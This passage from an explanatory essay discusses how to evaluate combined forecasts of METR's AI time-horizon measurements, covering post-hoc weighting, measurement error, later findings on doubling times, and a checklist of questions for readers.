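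We cannot rank these methods from one outcome, because the average, the adjustment and the mixture all use the same trend and the same panel, so a single surprise in AI progress helps or hurts several of them together. The measurements are also too coarse to support fine distinctions about AI's real ability. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the factor of 1.7 between the trend forecast and the panel's.

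Weights chosen after the outcome is known prove nothing either, because an analyst can find a weight that fits any outcome between the two forecasts. If the record ends at 4 hours, a weight of 29% on the trend would have been exactly right, and if it ends at 5 hours, 72% would have been. For most higher outcomes, the analyst could switch to the trend since 2024 and again find a weight that fits.

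New findings can lead to the same mistake if a forecaster uses them to revise the April forecast. Faisal gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months, which would have raised the horizon from 1.5 hours to 7.5 by the end of the year. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The 50% horizon rose through that stretch after 2023, from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth behind the 131-day rate may have been unusually easy to achieve. That would have been a good reason to forecast slower growth, but their paper only came out in October. A forecaster can still use either finding in a forecast for 2027.

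### Judging someone else's combined forecast

A reader should find out whether the forecast measures what they care about before checking its arithmetic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's ratio applied to the adjusted forecast, 4.9 hours would correspond to about nine minutes of OpenAI's internal work. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than the difference between test tasks and real ones. Newsroom America reports a related weakness in METR's November tests, where models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

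A reader can then ask:

1. Which data series, start date and scale did the forecaster use, and what would another defensible start date give?
2. Was every input available on the date of the forecast?
3. Did the people see the trend, or each other's answers, before they gave their own?
4. When did the forecaster choose the weights, and how much does the answer move if they change?
5. Does each adjustment rest on a specific fact that is missing from both the model and the human forecast?
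6. Does the range allow for errors in the latest measurement, as well as for a speed-up, a slowdown and a plateau?
7. Did the forecaster say in advance what would count as the outcome if the measure changed?
8. Has the forecaster saved the no-change, trend, human and final forecasts separately, and scored them on many questions?
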